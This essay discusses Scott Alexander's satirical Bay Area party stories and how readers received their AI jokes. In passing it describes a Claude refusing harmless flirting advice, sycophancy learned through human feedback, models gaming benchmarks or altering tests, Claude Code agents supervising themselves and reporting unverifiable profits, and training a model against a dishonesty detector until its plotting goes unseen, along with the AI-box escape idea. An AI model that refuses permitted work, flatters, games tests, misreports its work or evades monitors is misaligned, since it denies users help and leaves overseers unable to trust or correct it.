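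The reader who expected the party scene to end by mocking the economist Tyler Cowen had some reason to. Later that March, Alexander published *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). In it, he accused Cowen of arguing that AI will be fine because nobody can know how it will turn out.

In the autumn of 2024 he also told readers about new supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Scene Wiki's *Events* includes his remark that he had a personal connection to one part of the story behind the bill.

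In September 2025 Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who mean the title literally. He counted himself among the less certain people in AI safety. He wrote that this group expects AI to be exciting and transformative but sees some chance, perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent, that it will turn on humanity with catastrophic results.

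## Jokes about AI in the rest of the series, and the replies of AI people

None of the lines that readers quoted from *Ye Olde* mentions AI. The closest thing in the comments is a question about what AI prompt Alexander used for the picture. The story may contain an AI joke that nobody quoted, but AI probably isn't a large part of it. That would make the sixth party unusual, because AI people had appeared in the series since its second story, and by 2026 it was mostly about them and their products.

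### The AI Circle

In *Another*, which Astral Codex Ten published in autumn 2022, the AI people keep to one part of the room. They wear OpenAI T-shirts, except for a woman whose shirt reads SCALE IS ALL YOU NEED. The slogan adapts the title of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Believers in scale think AI will keep getting more capable if companies build bigger models of the same kind and train them on more data.

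"It's Art now," she says, referring to the AI image generators that had just become popular, and she expects science to be next. A man in a tie-dye cap asks whether she means a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. She worries instead that, even if everyone survives, people will have nothing left to think about.

He replies that 99% of people are already in this position. They can't contribute to science or philosophy, so they make up conspiracy theories, and they are living the good life. Once AIs have solved the great problems, everyone else will accuse them of hiding the truth and will invent worse answers. He thinks art is safe too, because people will call an AI's buffalo encased in tree sap pattern-matching but still call a human's tapir covered in toothpaste art.

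This argument is better than it looks. The woman assumes that thinking is only worth doing if nobody else can do it better, but people still play chess even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The narrator finds the discussion dull and goes off to flirt.

The AI company at this party generates myths. Its founder has fine-tuned a language model, which means he gave an existing model extra training on a narrow set of texts, in this case hundreds of myths. It can now write a myth about anything, including lunch. His free sample is about the Minotaur, but it also has Jesus crossing the Fiery Forest to find a magic helmet. The sample is a fair imitation of a language model's mistakes in 2022, since its parts are familiar and its sentences are fluent, but no such story exists.

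Later another guest assures the narrator that Jesus didn't beat the Minotaur in a day. By then the narrator is already using the absurd myth to understand his own evening. He has compared himself to Jesus in the forest, and he ends the night feeling as Jesus must have felt when he found the helmet.

### Zuckerberg and the wheelchair

AI companies were competing hard for staff when Astral Codex Ten published *Press Any Key* in summer 2025. In the story, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, lurches at the narrator in the street like an addict and offers him $5 million to build superintelligence. When the narrator says he knows nothing about AI, Zuckerberg offers him $50 million to learn. Then he begs for a GPU, a chip used to train AI, although he already has 600,000. Real offers may have been larger than those in the story. One reader asked whether Meta had really offered somebody $1.25 billion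 over four years.

The party is nearly empty because Zuckerberg has paid the guests a million dollars each to go home and label data for an AI to learn from. He has also bought the food. The only people left are effective altruists who refuse to work for a "capabilities company", one that makes AI more powerful.

John, formerly of the restaurant business and Skyhook, has built a wheelchair for people who can move only their eyes. It works like a text adventure, an old kind of computer game that describes each scene in words and waits for a command. A language model uses camera images of the room to write the description and the options. When the narrator tries it on a founder called Lucy, he can attack her or do roughly what he does at all the parties, which is ask for more information, praise her as a genius, condemn her as unethical, offer to invest or flirt.

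Lucy's company, Wobegon, surrounds a child at an online school with AI-generated classmates. She named it after Garrison Keillor's fictional town, where all the children are above average. Every real child at Wobegon can be above average because parents can order fake classmates who do worse.

The narrator chooses to flirt. The wheelchair runs on Anthropic's model, Claude, which refuses because some people may experience flirting as objectification. It offers to help him bake a cake instead. He switches to Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, and sees the words "searching: elon musk opinion how to flirt". Grok then asks Lucy to sign a non-disclosure agreement and have his children by IVF, and she slaps him. The Claude joke exaggerates a common complaint about overcautious models. The Grok joke is closer to fact, because that July users had found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before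 answering controversial questions.

The most technical joke concerns "concept vectors", which are a real tool in alignment research. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model responds to prompts about honesty and prompts about lying, then subtract the average of one set from the average of the other. The result is a direction, or vector, that roughly represents dishonesty. They can check how strongly the model's activations point that way during a new task, or push them the other way to make it more honest. (Alexander's guest talks about monitoring the model's "weights", but those stay the same while a model is running.)

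The narrator asks whether this would stop an AI from plotting. The guest doesn't know, because someone else handles that part of the research. Tesla has hired the guest to work on its humanoid robot, Optimus, and finally build "a robot whose eyes turn red when it goes evil".

A reader asked if this was a nod to representation engineering, the research that uses these vectors. Alexander thought so, and said he didn't know why people didn't use it more. Another reader brought up Zvi Mowshowitz's warning about "the most forbidden technique", which is to train a model against the detector that is supposed to catch it. If a company penalises a model whenever the detector goes off, the model may stop plotting, or it may learn to plot in a way the detector misses. Tesla's red eyes would stop being useful once somebody trained the robot to keep them from turning red.

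The story ends with Zuckerberg smashing the wheelchair and pulling out what he says is the last GPU in San Francisco.

### Parties thrown by AI

AIs host the party in *SOTA On*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast also carried in January 2026. In the story, Claude 4.5 Opus has "saturated" VendingBench, meaning it scores too well for the test to be informative. VendingBench is a real test in which an AI runs a simulated vending machine business. Alexander invented its successor, PartyBench, in which an AI throws a house party and is graded on the result.

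Opus, the largest of Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models, invites the coolest people in town and gracefully leaves out the narrator. The smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, do the same. His only invitation comes from haiku-3.8-open-mini-nonthinking, which he has never heard of. Nearly every part of the name suggests a lesser model. Haiku is the small model, 3.8 is an old version number, OpenAI uses "mini" for its cheaper models, and a "nonthinking" model answers without reasoning first. "Open" suggests that anybody can download it.

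A commenter soon announced that Anthropic's API unofficially supported this model. Another reader couldn't find it. A third guessed that the first commenter was joking, or that a fan at Anthropic had added the name as an alias for a real model.

Lucy, who also returns, has fired all her staff and replaced them with 74 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She then replaced herself with another copy, which fires any that do a bad job and brings in even more. Profits are up 20%, "according to my accountant's Claude Code". Since Claude Code does the work, supervises it and reports the results, Lucy would have no way of knowing if the figure was wrong. One reader recalled a Twitter conversation about somebody's team of five Claudes with a Claude as manager. It hadn't worked, but it gave "such a feeling of power".

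Another guest seems to be planning a data centre inside the video game Minecraft, on the grounds that real ones cost billions, raise electricity prices and waste water. Before she says "water", she checks that Andy Masley isn't in the room. Masley is a writer who often responds to complaints about AI's water use by saying that it is small. According to a reader, he posted on Substack that he was delighted to be in the story.

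Some of the jokes closely follow real news. In one, a court rules that a company may train AI on books only if it destroys the originals. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and throw them away, partly because each scan replaced a copy instead of adding one. The joke slightly exaggerates the ruling, which didn't make destroying the books a general condition.

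He also makes fun of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users. A guest explains that people like an AI that tells them they're right but hate knowing that it would say so regardless, so they want one that "genuinely agrees with them". A reader who was looking for a job recognised this. He had found ChatGPT's eagerness creepy, so he asked it to criticise his interview answers by the standards of a more senior post, and the criticism hurt his feelings.

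The line readers repeated most was the title of a book, *Regardless Of Whether Or Not Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It parodies the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but apparently means only that people are mortal. One reader said it might have helped their anxiety about AI more than anything else they had read online lately. The title also resembles a serious argument for building AI quickly, since some people hope AI will cure ageing.

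One joke about AI mistakes was an accident. Alexander had an AI draw the graph of PartyBench scores, and it marked Grok with the logo of z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Grok's maker, xAI. A reader congratulated him on the joke, but he hadn't noticed the wrong logo and credited GPT-5.2.

### The answer key

In Astral Codex Ten's tenth party story, *The Foothills Of* (August 2026), Rob has a sign on his door that reads "NO BENCHMARK ANSWER KEYS IN THIS BUILDING". Guests must leave their phones in a Faraday cage, here a box lined with aluminium foil to block radio signals. At the end, Vinaya takes a phone out of the box and says into it that a guest has an answer key. The lights go out, and the narrator hears noises like a cow among piranhas.

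Alexander never says who has come, but the most likely culprits are AI systems listening through the phone. Training rewards a model for high scores, and models sometimes learn to get the score without doing the task, for example by altering a test their program is supposed to pass. An AI that cared only about benchmarks would value an answer key above everything else. In *SOTA On*, the worst a benchmark could lead to was a bad party.

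Inside, Tran has started talking like a chatbot. He was socially anxious, and Dale Carnegie's advice made him sound like a bad salesman. Then he realised that AI companies had found the way of speaking that people like most. They ask people to rate a model's answers and train it to give more answers like the ones that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. So Tran tells people they're absolutely right, and says he now has dates almost every night.

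Tran's reasoning has a gap, because the raters compared one answer with another, and an answer that wins such a comparison can still be unbearable for a whole evening. Also, when the narrator asked whether he agreed that Taco Bell's contaminated lettuce was a marketing stunt, Tran restated the question at length and promised a more complete answer. The narrator flees and asks an effective altruist where he can join the protests to pause AI, but she works for a charity that takes children to see solar eclipses.

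Fiona does AI consciousness research for PornHub. Most people who study the subject worry that an AI might suffer, but her customers worry that it might be judging them, so she is trying to prove that the company's AI can never become self-aware. Her partner Istvan sells "ethical deepfakes". He says it would be wrong to have an AI undress a photograph of your professor, so he has generated tens of millions of imaginary porn stars in advance, enough for at least one to look exactly like her. You upload her photograph and his system finds the match. But the photograph still determines which naked picture you get, so the professor has the same reason to object.

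Nishin, a spiritual seeker, has heard of a group called Situational Awareness and hopes it teaches something about consciousness. The narrator tells him it's an investment firm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fund the same name as his 2024 essays predicting superhuman AI within the decade.

In 2022 the guests argued about what AI might eventually do to people, and the narrator could get away from the argument by crossing the room. By 2026 they mostly describe what AI has already done to their jobs, conversation and sex lives, and the narrator can no longer avoid the subject by moving to another part of the room.

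### The party becomes real

People in the AI Circle read the blog, and some wanted to attend parties like the ones in the stories. In the summer of 2023, Ricki Heicklen threw a party in Berkeley based on them. Sixty people came, according to the prediction market on attendance. They wore tags with their name, job and LessWrong karma, the points that other users award for posts.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, turned the evening into a story called *every every bay area house party bay area house party*. The host has two boxes attached to her shirt, and when a man tries to take just one, she slaps his hand away without looking. This refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone can predict whether you will take one box or two. The narrator wears a protective amulet reading "Allergic to Talking About AI".

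Ngo's best joke is about paperclips, which cover the kitchen floor. In a well-known thought experiment, a superhuman AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. A man at the party is selling paperclip futures because the expected number of paperclips in a few decades is "astronomical". The narrator buys three trillion in exchange for somebody else's soul. If an AI does turn the world into paperclips, they will be worthless and nobody will be left to take delivery, but one commenter defended the trade as better than getting a handful of paperclips now.

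Heicklen replied on LessWrong with mock outrage. She said the second box hadn't necessarily been empty, and that only her girlfriend had managed to take it. Her girlfriend still didn't know what was in it, she said, because Heicklen would never date anyone "irresponsible enough to let unknown entities out of a box". The joke refers to the old proposal to keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer, which fails if the AI can persuade someone to release it.

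She had also given each guest a share in the party's good effects, modeled on impact certificates, which let people buy and sell credit for charitable work. The only effect she could trace was Ngo's story, which had taken time he could have spent on alignment, so each guest's share was a small debt.

Her favourite part of the night involved an Orthodox rabbi who had never heard of rationality or effective altruism. The guests tried to explain by asking which of Peter Singer's works he had read. Eventually he said he understood that they tithe 10% of their earnings, go on pilgrimages to conferences, and expect a superhuman power to bring either destruction or universal peace. When he added that it sounded a little like a cult, several people excitedly shouted "Yes!!"

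Dave Kasten's *Every Bay Area "Walled Compound"* uses the same form but is set at Lighthaven, the Berkeley conference venue run by the people behind LessWrong. A monk is there because of one inaccurate electronic message about Petrov Day, which honours Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Later, a former evangelical spends an hour trying to argue the narrator out of being Jewish with Yudkowsky's essays. The narrator doesn't have the heart to tell him that debating God in pairs over a shared set of texts is very Jewish.

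The makers of *Out of This Box*, a musical in the same style, used the comments on *Press Any Key* to advertise its first public performances, in Berlin that September. They had already tried out a version at an effective altruism conference. The musical is meant to introduce AI safety to the general public and persuade people in tech to take the ethics of their work seriously. That is harder than amusing people who already know the subject, which is mostly what Alexander's stories do.

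The series had also given strangers something to talk about. In a fictionalised account of a readers' weekend in Munich in March 2026, a man puts on a voice and asks a stranger about his AI startup. The stranger says it's going well and they hope to close a funding round soon. Somebody explains that the question was a joke from a satirical blog series, and the stranger says, "But I do have an AI startup." Later, during a discussion of the price of GPUs, someone warns the others to keep their voices down in case Zuckerberg comes to steal them. Unlike Alexander's narrator, the narrator of this account ends up feeling at home.

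### What readers object to

Readers most often have trouble with the references. One reader of *Press Any Key* understood half of them at best. Another said *SOTA On* was the first story with several jokes they had to google, and took googling them instead of asking an AI as further proof of falling behind. A man who works in medicine from his home in Appalachia counted the layers of background he would have to explain before anyone he knew could laugh at "if anyone builds it, everyone diets".

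These readers enjoyed the stories anyway, but the problem has grown as the stories have included more AI. A reader can follow the tapir in toothpaste without knowing anything about AI, but the invitation from haiku-3.8-open-mini-nonthinking isn't very funny unless you know what AI companies call their products, and those names change every few months.

One reader of *Ye Olde* commented only "I wish this was funny". Another found the stories "more and more painful" but asked Alexander to keep writing them, so the comment was probably praise. Later readers had more specific complaints. One couldn't laugh at a prediction in *Press Any Key* that Musk's many children will all go mad at fifty, because it seemed too likely. Another had followed AI cookery since 2015, when IBM's Chef Watson suggested a pear sandwich with 22 slices of bread and no pears. This reader thought the AI-made food in *SOTA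 On* was wrong in the same childish way, and that a modern system's mistakes would be stranger. The criticism of the food is fair, but the jokes about flattery and Lucy's Claudes are about faults that current models do have.

A more serious criticism comes from theahura (2026) in *Notes from the SF Peptide Scene*, an essay about people who inject experimental drugs for weight loss and health. It describes Alexander's narrator as a stand-in for the author and "the only sane man left alive, apparently", among guests who don't realise that they are the joke. If so, the stories flatter readers by letting them see everything through the one sensible person in the room. theahura nevertheless says the parties are real and as absurd as Alexander's versions. A commenter on the essay disagreed, saying that in more than a decade among startup executives in San Francisco, he had met some of the people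 involved but had never been to a peptide party.

The charge is partly right, because the narrator usually gets to make the sensible objection. But he isn't much better than the other guests. In *Press Any Key* he knocks Zuckerberg down and walks off whistling. In *Foothills* he meets Behram, the guest Vinaya accuses of having the answer key. Behram's recruitment firm specialises in people named in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The narrator is horrified, but he still has to weigh the referral bonus for introducing Behram to Istvan against his immortal soul. Then he asks Vinaya to stop Behram and tells her he'll do "anything".
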